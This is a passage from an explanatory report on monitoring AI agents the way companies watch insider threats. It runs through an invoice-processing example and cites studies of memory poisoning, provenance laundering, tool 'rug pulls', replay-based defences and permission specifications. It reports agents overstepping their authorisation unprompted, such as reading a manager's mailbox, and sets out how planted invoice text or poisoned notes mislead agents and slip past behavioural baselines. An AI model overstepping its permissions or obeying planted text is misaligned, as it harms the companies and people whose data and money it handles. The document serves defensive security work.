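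Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) describe much the same difficulties in *Rising From the Ashes*. They write that detectors still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. To tell an attack from unusual but legitimate work, an analyst has to consider the person's role, current task and data, and a model trained at one company rarely works at another. They suggest that AI agents could build baselines for each person and role and explain why an event looks suspicious, but they don't test this.

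### What carries over to agents

Much of the information in Ruth's case has a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Information about an employee | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Job description | Instructions and permissions |
| Transfer record | Record of new tools, models and notes |
| Foreign contacts | Text from outsiders that the agent has read |
| Keystrokes and screen captures | The full trace |
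| Debts, demotions and disputes | None |

The last row covers a large part of insider-threat work. The National Insider Threat Task Force suggests that programmes consider bankruptcies, arrests and credit reports, and some hubs employ behavioural scientists to interpret people's motives. An invoice agent has no debts and can't lose a promotion. A model update or a bad note may change its behaviour, but neither gives the monitor the kind of warning that an employee's money troubles might.

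In other ways agents are easier to watch. A company can log every tool call, and the agent has no private life to intrude on, although the log may contain personal data about customers and staff. The company can also copy an agent, replay its past sessions and restore its earlier notes, but restoring the notes won't bring back a payment that has already gone out. It can test a copy with a fake invoice without accusing anyone. Because suspending an agent doesn't damage a career, the company can act on weaker evidence than it would need against Ruth.

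Copying also helps when only one agent has a role. If a company has a single agent for customs forms, it can keep a copy from January and run both on the same forms, with the old copy's actions disabled. The old copy then serves as a peer, though it will share any faults the agent already had in January.

### Copies as witnesses

Peer comparison assumes that colleagues don't all go wrong at once. Suppose each of 20 clerks has a 5% chance of picking up a bad habit in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least half of them pick it up is about one in 90 million. Now suppose 20 agents share one set of notes, and there is a 5% chance that a bad note gets into it and changes all of them. The chance that at least half go wrong is then one in 20.

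Most groups lie somewhere between these extremes. If r is the correlation between the behaviour of any two members, a group of n gives as much information about the average for its role as this many independent members:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.5, the 20 invoice agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, or 2. For the same reason, pooling the copies' sessions protects a shared baseline much less than pooling sessions from 20 independent agents would. Agents that run on a different language model and keep separate notes would make better peers, as would clerks who process a sample of the same invoices.

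The same weakness affects the two-person rule, which requires two people for a sensitive task. Gardner and colleagues recommend it because employees are less likely to do harm if they first have to persuade a colleague to join in. But if two copies of an invoice agent have read the same bad note or planted instruction, the second may approve a payment for the same reason the first proposed it, without being persuaded.

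### Signed membership in the AEBA draft

The AEBA draft defines a peer group by a list of its members, which also gives the group's identifier, its purpose and the dates for which the list is valid. An authority that the monitor trusts signs the list. The monitor has to check the signature, and the authority can withdraw it.

Sharif includes signed membership mainly to stop agents from lying about their group. Suppose the invoice company also has backup agents that copy whole databases every night. If a hijacked invoice agent could declare itself a backup agent, it could copy the supplier database without looking unusual. Signed membership would also stop an attacker from creating dozens of fake agents that all send data to the same address to make that behaviour look normal for the group.

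A signature proves that an agent belongs to a group, but not that the group is a good standard of comparison. The draft's required fields for a peer group omit the members' language model and whether they share notes, so a monitor couldn't tell from the list that 20 members are copies of one agent. All 20 could follow the same bad note and still have valid signatures.

The company also has to update the list when an agent's role changes. If it gives an invoice agent the job of handling refunds but leaves that agent in the old group, the monitor will compare the agent with the wrong peers, as an agency would with Ruth if its directory still listed her under the budget office.

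### Calling agents insiders

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, revised its insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The new material on AI covers people who use it to deceive employees, but doesn't treat AI agents as insiders. Several security executives regard this as a gap, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

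One of them, Rex Booth of SailPoint, counts agents as insiders because they work inside a company with legitimate credentials, which makes it hard to tell an attack from a mistake. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust points out that an agent with broad, lasting permissions can expose data without any human intending it. Both companies sell access-control products, so they benefit if customers extend insider programmes to agents. But the argument doesn't depend on their products, because CERT's definition of an insider threat already includes accidental harm, and the National Insider Threat Task Force defines a "user" to include a system process acting on someone's behalf.

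Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that companies should establish baselines for agents as they do for people, but that those baselines will look fundamentally different. Activity at 3 a.m. may be worth checking in an employee, but an agent may work all night and contact dozens of services within seconds. Sharif calls an agent "insider-style" when it acts outside its intended scope, yet also writes that attacks such as planted instructions have no human analogue. That may be overstated, since fraudsters also deceive employees with false emails. The bigger difference is that one text can deceive every copy of an agent.

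Comparing agents to employees works well for access and review. Both can keep permissions they no longer need, and a record of what changed can explain an alarm when the trace alone can't. The comparison is misleading when it leads a security team to look for a disloyal individual. If an invoice agent pays a fraudster because of a bad note, replacing the agent with a fresh copy that reads the same notes won't fix the problem.

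## Tracing a change in behaviour to its cause

A deviation score measures how much an agent's behaviour has changed, but not why. A new tax-code tool could increase the calls in a session from 6 to 12, and so could an attacker who makes the agent copy supplier records. A company can look for the cause in a record of changes to the agent, much as it would check an employee's transfer record. If it has no such record, it can rerun the agent with one part changed and see whether the odd behaviour goes away.

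### Signed change records

The AEBA draft requires a signed event whenever someone deploys new code, updates a dependency (external software the agent relies on) or changes the model version. If behaviour shifts abruptly without such an event beforehand, the monitor treats the shift as suspect. Sharif includes this rule to catch attackers who replace an agent's model, skills or dependencies with malicious versions. Each event also carries a sequence number and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous event, so deleting a record leaves a detectable gap.

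Suppose a signed event on Tuesday morning records the update that gave the invoice agents their tax-code tool, and their sessions get longer within the hour. The reviewer sees the event beside the alarms and can deal with all of them at once. Without the event, the reviewer would have good reason to check whether someone had tampered with the agents.

An event that comes before a shift didn't necessarily cause it, and the rule sets no time limit between the two. If the company updates its agents every week and accepts any event from the previous two days as an explanation, about 29% of unrelated shifts will seem explained, and with daily updates all of them will. The signature also proves only who recorded the update. If a developer installs a poisoned dependency through the normal process, the event is genuine and the shift looks explained.

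### Changes that leave no record

A note that an agent writes for itself may leave no such event. The April version of the AEBA draft has eight categories of events, including tools, payments, skills and deployment, but none for memory. If the invoice agents save notes by calling a tool, each write appears as one tool event among more than a million a month. The rule about abrupt shifts checks for deployment events, so it would treat a shift caused by a note as unexplained. A company could, but need not, define its own memory event in the draft's "custom" category.

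The provider of a language model can also change it without telling the company. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point that name at a newer version at any time. A dated name is safer but may not be enough, since the apparent silent update in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* happened under a dated name.

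Outside tools cause the same problem. In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other companies' software. In a "rug pull", a tool behaves well until the agent trusts it, then starts doing harm. Without a defence, agents built on six language models resisted none of these attacks. Their defence, also called MCPShield, tests each tool on invented data, isolates it while it runs, and regularly reviews its history. With it, the agents resisted between 78.5% and 97.5% of the attacks on average, depending on the model.

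An unexplained shift may also be chance. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran the same financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 grading criteria. From one run to the next, between 15 and 28 criteria switched from pass to fail or back, and a single question could cost from 0.16 to 5.43 times as much as before. A company that tested an agent once before an update and once after could easily blame the update for a difference of this size. The invoice company's daily averages cover thousands of sessions and are much steadier, but its test sets are probably small enough to have this problem.

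### Starting again after a model change

*Recursive Governance*, a July 2026 proposal for financial institutions, would require a company to suspend an agent immediately when its model version changes, discard its baseline and clear its store of recent behaviour. The agent then has to pass a set of behavioural tests, and the company builds a new baseline from the results. The paper sorts agents into three tiers by risk and allows no exemptions for the top two. The invoice agents would probably be in one of those two, because they make payments that nobody routinely reviews.

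The baseline here is an average embedding of the agent's written reasoning. It requires at least 500 samples for the top tier, 200 for the second and 50 for the third, and people must check at least 10% of them. For a top-tier agent, they must check at least 50 samples, which takes about four hours at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour.

Suspending the agents disrupts the invoice company far more than the checking does. The agents handle about 6,700 invoices a day, and those invoices have to wait during a suspension. If revalidation takes one day, the agents are out of service 3% of the time with monthly updates, 14% with weekly updates, and all of the time with daily updates.

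A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent gets in every session, also triggers revalidation. For top-tier agents, the software compares a hash of the prompt with the approved hash in every session and suspends the agent if they differ. This check doesn't suit agents that are supposed to learn. If the invoice company stores the agents' notes in the prompt, every new note will lead to a suspension, but if it stores them anywhere else, the agents can rewrite all of them without triggering the check.

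The rule makes the most sense when the provider replaces the old model without warning, because the company then has no tested version to go back to. If the old version is still available, the company could avoid most of the delay by using it while testing the new one on past invoices with payments switched off. But the software checks with the provider for new versions, hourly for the top tier and daily for the second, so it would presumably miss an update that kept the same name.

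A new baseline also needs a new threshold. For a top-tier agent, the monitor compares the average of 500 validation samples with the average of the latest 100 sessions. One shortcut is to set the threshold by splitting the 500 samples in half and measuring how far apart the two averages are by chance. But an average of 100 sessions varies more than an average of 250, so the resulting threshold is too low. In the paper's simulation, a monitor with this threshold flagged healthy top-tier agents about 90% of the time. Setting the threshold from random samples of 500 and 100 fixed this.

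With the better threshold, the monitor flagged all seven agents that the researchers had made drift and none of the other ten. The simulation used random numbers in place of real reasoning, and the drift was large, so the result tests the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the rule would work on real agents.

### The same memory on another model

Companies often assume that an agent will stay the same if they move its instructions and memory to a new model. In November 2026, Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this assumption in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same persona, an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same memory of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners.

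In each test, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a workplace scenario with several possible actions, and finally challenged its choice. The 96 test items covered 12 regulated fields. Another language model judged whether the agent's final choice followed the rules.

Kang and colleagues ran every item five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs across the three models. The first condition used the persona and memory, and the second repeated it in a fresh session to measure ordinary variation. The third removed both to show how the model behaved without them. The fourth added a message telling the agent that its underlying system had changed and that it should keep to its principles.

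| Model | Followed the rules, with persona and memory | Effect of persona and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Fresh sessions on the same model differed by at most 0.8 points. Gemma differed from GLM by 3.3 points and from DeepSeek by 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only barely. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which chance could explain. The persona and memory clearly helped only Gemma, and the message about staying the same had no clear effect on any model.

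In the first step, every agent in every run expressed a strong commitment to the rules, so asking an agent whether it will still follow company policy after a model change would have revealed nothing.

These differences are small, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also wrote the notes themselves, so the study doesn't show what happens to notes an agent has built up through its own work. But Kang and colleagues' controls would be useful to any company that changes models. Repeating the old set-up shows how much variation to expect, and running each model without the notes shows what the notes contribute.

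The same method can separate two changes that happen together. Suppose the invoice company changes its model and its agents' notes in the same week, and the agents begin to skip the purchase-order check more often. It then tests all four combinations:

| | Old notes | New notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% skipped | 2% skipped |
| New model | 1% skipped | 9% skipped |

The new model alone adds nothing, and the new notes alone add 1 point. The other 7 points appear only when the company combines the two. A change record would list two updates that each looked nearly harmless when tested alone.

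### Explaining a failure from its trace

When several notes or tools could have caused a change in behaviour, a reviewer can read the trace and try to explain which one did. Galeone and colleagues examined how reliable such explanations are. They had a language model analyse 20 failed sessions of their finance agent, then sorted the failures by who would have to fix them. Thirteen were assigned to whoever writes the agent's instructions, three to the engineers responsible for its tools, and four to the people responsible for the model.

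Four other language models read the same traces without seeing the analysis, and they described the same fault as the analyser in 75 of 80 comparisons. But when asked where the fault belonged, they blamed the model in 66 of 80 answers and the instructions in one. Galeone and colleagues think these readers were judging who made the mistake rather than who could fix it. A company therefore has to decide what it means by a cause before it counts causes. If an invoice agent follows a bad note, the model made the mistake, but deleting the note may be the quickest remedy.

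A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In one session, according to the analyser, correcting a single decision would have fixed every later calculation. But the agent had made that decision differently in another run of the same question and still failed all eight checks. Rerunning a session with one thing changed tests an explanation better than reading the session more closely.

### Replaying a session without one memory

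*DriftGuard*, from November 2026, uses such reruns to find which memory made an agent go wrong. The reruns are too slow to do during ordinary work, so the researchers do them in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results.

The replay begins after the agent has retrieved four memories and just before it acts. The software saves the state of the agent and its tools, then continues the session twice from that point. One run uses the original memories. In the other, a language model has neutralised one of them by removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts. Everything else stays the same as far as possible, including the random seed that influences the agent's choices.

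The software then compares the two versions and records four yes-or-no results:

- whether the agent's next action changed, for example to a different tool or a different destination
- whether an attack that had succeeded now failed
- whether a breach of the rules disappeared
- whether the agent now completed a task that it had failed before

The last three count only improvements. If neutralising a memory makes the agent fail a task, that is not evidence that the memory was harmful. The researchers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result, because agents vary from run to run.

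They then train a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict the four results from what is known before the agent acts, including the task, the session history and the memories. A memory's risk score is the highest of the four predictions. In use, DriftGuard rewrites any memory whose score reaches a set threshold, and the agent continues with the new version.

Risk depends on the session as well as the memory. A note that is harmless when an agent looks up an invoice may be dangerous when the agent makes a payment. Removing the session's history from the predictor's input lowered its average precision (measured across all thresholds) from 0.61 to 0.47 on one set of tests.

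The detection tests used three collections of memory attacks. MINJA involves clinical records, AgentPoison involves planning for self-driving cars, and MPBench covers six classes of attack on various agents. Training used 80% of the traces, tuning 10% and testing 10%. The strongest competitor was Claude Opus 5, which was given labelled examples and asked to estimate the same four results. The table gives the figures for agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna. Random guessing would give an average precision equal to the share of harmful memories.

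| Test data | Harmful memories | Average precision: DriftGuard | Average precision: Claude Opus 5 | Caught by DriftGuard at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 73% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 55% |

DriftGuard was clearly better than the competitor, but it still made many mistakes. On MPBench, a 10% false-positive rate means only about 19% of the memories it flags are harmful. If each invoice session used four notes, the same rate would make it rewrite about 80,000 harmless notes a month. No reviewer has to read them, but a bad rewrite could remove a useful lesson. In the researchers' tests, agents completed far fewer tasks when the threshold was so low that DriftGuard rewrote almost everything.

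DriftGuard worked better as a defence than one might expect from these figures. In the hardest test, where dormant memories took effect only on certain topics, 77.4% of attacks succeeded without protection. DriftGuard reduced this to 3.3%, compared with 11.7% for the next best defence, A-MemGuard. With DriftGuard, the agents also completed 56.1% of their tasks, up from 11.5%. Across all nine combinations of attack and test environment, DriftGuard let through between 3.3% and 6.2% of attacks.

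DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds and about 1,000 tokens to each task, while A-MemGuard added 6.2 seconds and 2,600 tokens. Replaying the session for every memory would have taken roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. About 80% of DriftGuard's delay came from rewriting, so it would probably add less delay at a company with few suspicious notes. These figures exclude the replays needed to produce the training data.

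Changing one memory at a time can miss harm that comes from several. In one test, three of the four retrieved memories led the agent to the same false transaction code. Neutralising any one of them would leave two others with the same effect, so a replay might make each one look harmless. The trained predictor still flagged all three, but the researchers acknowledge that their training data don't capture how memories interact.

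DriftGuard also relies on known kinds of attack. The researchers could label an attack as successful because they knew what the attacker wanted. They warn that rewriting memories may not protect an agent from attacks unlike those they tested. They didn't test false lessons that an agent learns without an attacker, such as a note that freight charges never need confirming.

### Where a note came from

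Replay can show that a note changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent had good reason to believe the note. To judge that, the company needs the note's provenance, a record of where its content came from and how it has changed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the source type, the time, the agent that wrote the note, the supporting evidence, any later changes and the agent's confidence. It also recommends separating what an agent observed from what it inferred.

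Agents easily lose track of where information came from when they summarise it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow in future. The agent's summary describes the workflow as the user's own. The page's instruction now seems to have the user's authority, and a filter that looks for suspicious wording may find nothing wrong.

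In one test, 28 of 30 attacks led to an unauthorised action when the language model Qwen2.5-14B wrote such summaries. With a smaller model and different tasks, only 8% of attacks succeeded, but 99% of the summaries still presented outside content as the user's own or as approved. A failed attack can therefore still leave a misleading summary that causes trouble later.

Xu and colleagues propose having the software around the agent record each source in a field that the agent can't edit. A claim in a note gets no more authority than its least trusted source. Before the agent acts, the software finds the notes that support the action and checks whether they have enough authority for the action's risk. An agent may use a web page to decide what to read next, but a purchase needs a recorded confirmation from the user for that particular action and target.

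This stopped every unauthorised high-risk action in the main tests and allowed every confirmed one. When the source was only written into the text of the note, with no check before each action, attacks still succeeded in 97% to 100% of the synthetic cases.

The protection depends on accurate labels. With 20% of the source labels missing, no attack got through, but the agents completed only 81% of legitimate actions. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Every legitimate high-risk action in the tests came with a confirmation, so the tests don't show how often a user would have to provide one.

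A stricter rule would be hard to use at the invoice company. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes MemLineage, a system that refuses actions that trace back to an outside source. Every payment to a supplier begins with an outside invoice, so the company needs a way for a person to approve what the agents have learned from an invoice.

### Two notes about a bank account

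Suppose an invoice agent pays a long-standing supplier, Harlow Paper, into an account it has never used before. The agent's notes contain the line "Finance confirmed Harlow's new account", followed by the number. This could have happened in two ways.

In the first case, Harlow emailed the company about its new account. A clerk called Harlow on the number already on file, checked the details and entered a confirmation, and the agent wrote its note. In the second case, a fraudster sent an invoice and claimed in the small print that Finance had confirmed the new account. The agent summarised the invoice and wrote the same note.

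| Check | Real notice | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation score | High for a new account | High for a new account |
| Deployment event | None | None |
| Wording of the note | Finance confirmed it | Finance confirmed it |
| Replay without the note | Pays the old account | Pays the old account |
| Source recorded by the software | Supplier's email, then a clerk's confirmation | Invoice only |

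Replay correctly identifies the note as the cause in both cases, but doesn't show which payment is correct. If Harlow has closed its old account, removing the real note would make the payment fail. DriftGuard's rewriting step works from the text of the note, so it would have no basis for treating the two notes differently. Its training labels wouldn't help either, because the company doesn't yet know whether the account belongs to an attacker.

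The two cases differ only in the last row. The software has to link the clerk's confirmation to both Harlow and the account number, or a fraudster could use a confirmation meant for another supplier. The check can still fail if the clerk calls a number printed on the fraudulent invoice. Xu and colleagues rely on other defences to handle attacks that trick someone into giving a real confirmation.

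### When the cause is known and permitted

A change in behaviour can be unsafe even when its cause is known. In the banking audit, Li and Zhu knew exactly what the agent had learned, but unauthorised account changes still became more common.

The real notice from Harlow could lead to the same kind of trouble. After the clerk confirms the account, the agent might write a broader note that Harlow's requests to change its bank details are reliable. This note would help the next fraudster who posed as Harlow. Permission limits might block the payment whatever its cause, but the change record would not reveal the danger, because the company can trace the note to a real email, a careful clerk and a learning process it allows.

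A change without a known cause may be harmless. An unannounced model update could make an agent more careful, and a company that reversed every unexplained change would lose such improvements. A missing record of the change is a good reason to investigate, but the investigation has to examine what the agent now does as well as look for the cause.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (September 2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and listed 13 open research questions. One is how to tell legitimate learning from changes in an agent's beliefs that an attacker has caused, and how to undo the damage without losing useful lessons. They note that the problem gets harder when agents summarise and rewrite their own memories. Even a complete method for telling the two apart would not cover the broader note about Harlow, because no attacker was involved in it.

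Removing the effects of a bad note is also difficult. If the company discovers on 20 March that an agent wrote a bad note on 3 March, it could restore the notes from 2 March, but it would lose everything the agents had learned since. Deleting only the bad note would leave any later notes based on it. With good provenance records, the company could find those notes and keep the unrelated ones. But some of the affected notes will mix the bad information with a correct lesson, and a person may have to rewrite them one by one.

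## Permissions and pre-approved changes as a fixed reference

A company can define an agent's normal behaviour by writing down what the agent may do, instead of inferring it from what the agent has done. This gives the monitor a fixed reference that the agent's later behaviour does not alter. A payment limit, for example, works the same way whether the agent exceeds it because of a fraudster, a bad note or a new model. A frozen behavioural baseline is also fixed, but it flags every useful change, while written rules can allow for some changes in advance.

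### Specification-based detection

The idea comes from work in the 1990s on Unix programs that run with an administrator's powers even when an ordinary user starts them. Weaknesses in these programs had let outsiders break into computers and ordinary users take full control of them. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that signatures were little help because these weaknesses were subtle and very hard to find.

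Calvin Ko's doctoral dissertation, *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (1996), described an alternative. A year later, Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt described a working system. They wrote a specification of each program's intended behaviour, and their software scanned the computer's logs for operations that violated it. For example, a specification might let a program that changes passwords write only to the password file.

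Ko and colleagues wrote specifications for 15 programs. Their method can catch an attack on an unknown weakness if the attack makes the program do something its specification forbids. At about the same time, Forrest and colleagues were learning the normal behaviour of Unix programs from traces. Writing specifications by hand takes more expert work than learning from traces, but a permitted action raises no alarm, however rare it is.

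A short specification for the invoice agents might look like this:

| | What an agent may do | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoices, supplier records and purchase orders, check tax codes, write notes, email suppliers, schedule payments | Security team |
| Data | Open records from the past two years, for the supplier that sent the invoice | Security team |
| Payment limits | Pay up to $10,000, and at most $50 more than the purchase order | Finance director |
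| Destinations | Pay only accounts that a clerk has confirmed by phone, and email only addresses on file | Two clerks together |
| Time | Take no further action once the payment is scheduled | Security team |

Software outside the agent checks each tool call against these rules before the call runs. It holds the payment in the bank-change fraud, despite the low deviation score, because no clerk has confirmed the account. The tax-code tool has to be added to the list only once, and after that the check is the same whether a session has 6 calls or 12.

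The agents can't change any of the rules. In the original fraud, the agent had permission to update a supplier's account number. If it kept that permission, the list of approved accounts would change with the agent's behaviour, just as a rolling baseline does.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents often exceed their permissions even when nobody is attacking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this. "Drift" here means that an agent goes beyond what its task authorises within a single session because the extra access seems useful, rather than that it changes over weeks.

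The study defines an authorisation boundary as:

B = (D, T, S, H)

D is the data the agent may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task, and H how long the agent may continue. A session counts as drift if the agent takes at least one action outside B in pursuit of the user's goal, without planted instructions. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The contact record contains everything the agent needs, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

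Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task had a permitted way to finish and several tempting shortcuts. The temptation came from ordinary details in the tools' results, such as a mention of an upcoming board meeting, never from an instruction. Software compared each tool call with a list of forbidden calls for that task. A language model judged separately whether the agent had completed the task.

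The table shows six of the 13 models. In these runs, the models called tools directly, without extra planning software.

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
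| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Across the 13 models, those that completed more tasks also overstepped more (a correlation of 0.86), partly because an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. The correlation also depends heavily on differences between model families. When Cao and colleagues compared individual runs and controlled for model family and field, they found no clear link between completing a task and overstepping in the same run. Model size alone didn't explain the differences in overstepping, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less than the smallest.

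The overstepping was consistent across four runs of the tasks. The standard deviation of each model's overall rate was less than 2 percentage points, and the same tasks tended to lead to overstepping each time. For the three models that overstepped most, a task that led to overstepping at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of runs.

This persistence is a problem for a behavioural baseline. If an agent reads a manager's mailbox in half its sessions while the company is collecting baseline data, the monitor will treat this as normal. A rule against reading the mailbox would catch the first attempt.

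Overstepping was usually avoidable. For 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models succeeded at least once without overstepping. Models completed another 5% only by overstepping, and never completed the rest. A reviewer who checked 20 tasks by hand found a problem with the permitted path in six of them, so some tasks may have been less fair than intended.

The rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test. They tried draft tasks on two of the 13 models and sent tasks back for revision if agents overstepped in fewer than two of eight trial runs. The agents also learned nothing between sessions, so the study doesn't show whether experience makes overstepping more common.

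Cao and colleagues also ran four of the models with software that made them plan before acting. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then overstepped in only 8% of runs, down from 61%. But among the runs in which it stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. A company that measured only violations would have seen a great improvement and missed the drop in completed tasks.

### Planned changes to medical devices

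A fixed list of permissions doesn't specify which changes to the agent itself are acceptable. Medical regulators have a similar problem with devices that learn. In the United States, a manufacturer generally must file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that keeps learning, this could require a submission for every important update.

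In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a manufacturer make such a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has already approved or cleared. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
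- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

A plan can cover both automatic updates and those that need a person's approval. The guidance also calls for test data that was not used to train the algorithm, generally from different sites.

Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, Section 515C requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. This fixed reference prevents a series of planned updates from gradually shifting the standard for later devices.

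The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). Its page for this version lists the guidance as final and describes the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but section 515C is law.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

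The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception, in paragraph 4, for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the assessment must have covered the changes. A general statement that the system will improve with use would probably not be enough.

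This year's amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the exception. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that they came into force on 27 July 2026. The official text replaces paragraph 3 of Article 43 and leaves paragraph 4 unchanged. But it postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exception will therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

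Providers also have little guidance on how to use it. In June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to Schnurr. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

Schnurr points out that providers choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A broad scope saves them from repeating the assessment, so they have a reason to include as many future changes as they can. How much protection the rule gives will depend on whether assessors reject plans that are too vague to test.

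Even a precise plan for changing one system can miss harm to another. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system was tested with the old estimates, so it may perform worse after the update, although nobody has changed it.

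### A change plan for the invoice agents

An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and it certainly isn't a medical device. But the invoice company could write a similar plan for its own use:

| Permitted change | Test before use | Limit | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on how a supplier bills | Nightly run on 1,000 test invoices, with payments switched off | No note may approve an account, raise a limit or waive a check | Restore the previous day's notes |
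| Tools that only look things up | Test invoices, plus invoices with planted instructions | The agent may read at most 5% more text from outsiders than the first approved version | Remove the tool and the notes that depend on it |
| Order of steps | Test invoices | The purchase-order check must come before payment | Restore the old workflow |
| New language model | All of the above, then a week's trial on two of the 20 copies | No change in permissions | Return to the old model |

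Anything else, such as a tool for issuing refunds, needs a separate review.

Under this plan, an agent proposes notes during the day and can use them only after they pass that night's test. The tests add about 15% to the agents' workload of about 6,700 invoices a day. Invoices that clerks handled would be better for the tests. The company shouldn't use ones the agents have already processed, because the agents' notes may contain the answers.

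The company has to set the acceptance criteria before it sees any results. Suppose an update passes only if the agents check the purchase order for all 1,000 test invoices. Passing would show, with 95% confidence, that they skip the check less than 0.3% of the time. With 200,000 sessions a month, they could still skip it up to 600 times a month, so the software must also check each real payment.

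The one-week trial has a similar weakness. Two copies complete about 4,700 sessions in a week, and the chance that any of them is harmful is about 5%. The trial can reveal crashes and delays but probably won't show how the new model responds to fraud. The company needs the invoices with planted instructions to test that.

The plan also has to limit the total change. If each monthly update could raise an error rate by 0.5 percentage points over the previous version, 12 updates could raise it by 6 points. The company avoids this by comparing every version with the first one it approved, much as section 515C requires for new medical devices.

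The company has to be able to roll back quickly, so it needs to keep the old notes, tools and workflow and decide in advance when to return to them. It might roll back if a single payment goes to an unconfirmed account, or if the agents' held payments double in a day. It can't promise to restore the old language model unless the provider keeps that version available.

### Harm within the permissions

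An agent can obey every rule and still do harm. The specification lets the agents pay up to $50 more than the purchase order to cover freight. A dishonest supplier that sends 500 invoices a month could add a false $50 charge to each and take $25,000 a month without the agents breaking a rule. A monthly limit on each supplier's extra charges would reduce the loss, but someone would have to think of this fraud beforehand to set one.

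Permitted actions can also add up to a risk that none of them poses alone. In Li and Zhu's banking audit, the agents that learned with SkillOpt made more read calls, which exposed them more often to planted text. All of those calls would have complied with a list of allowed tools. The change plan's limit on outside text is meant to catch this effect, but the company has to measure it across many sessions.

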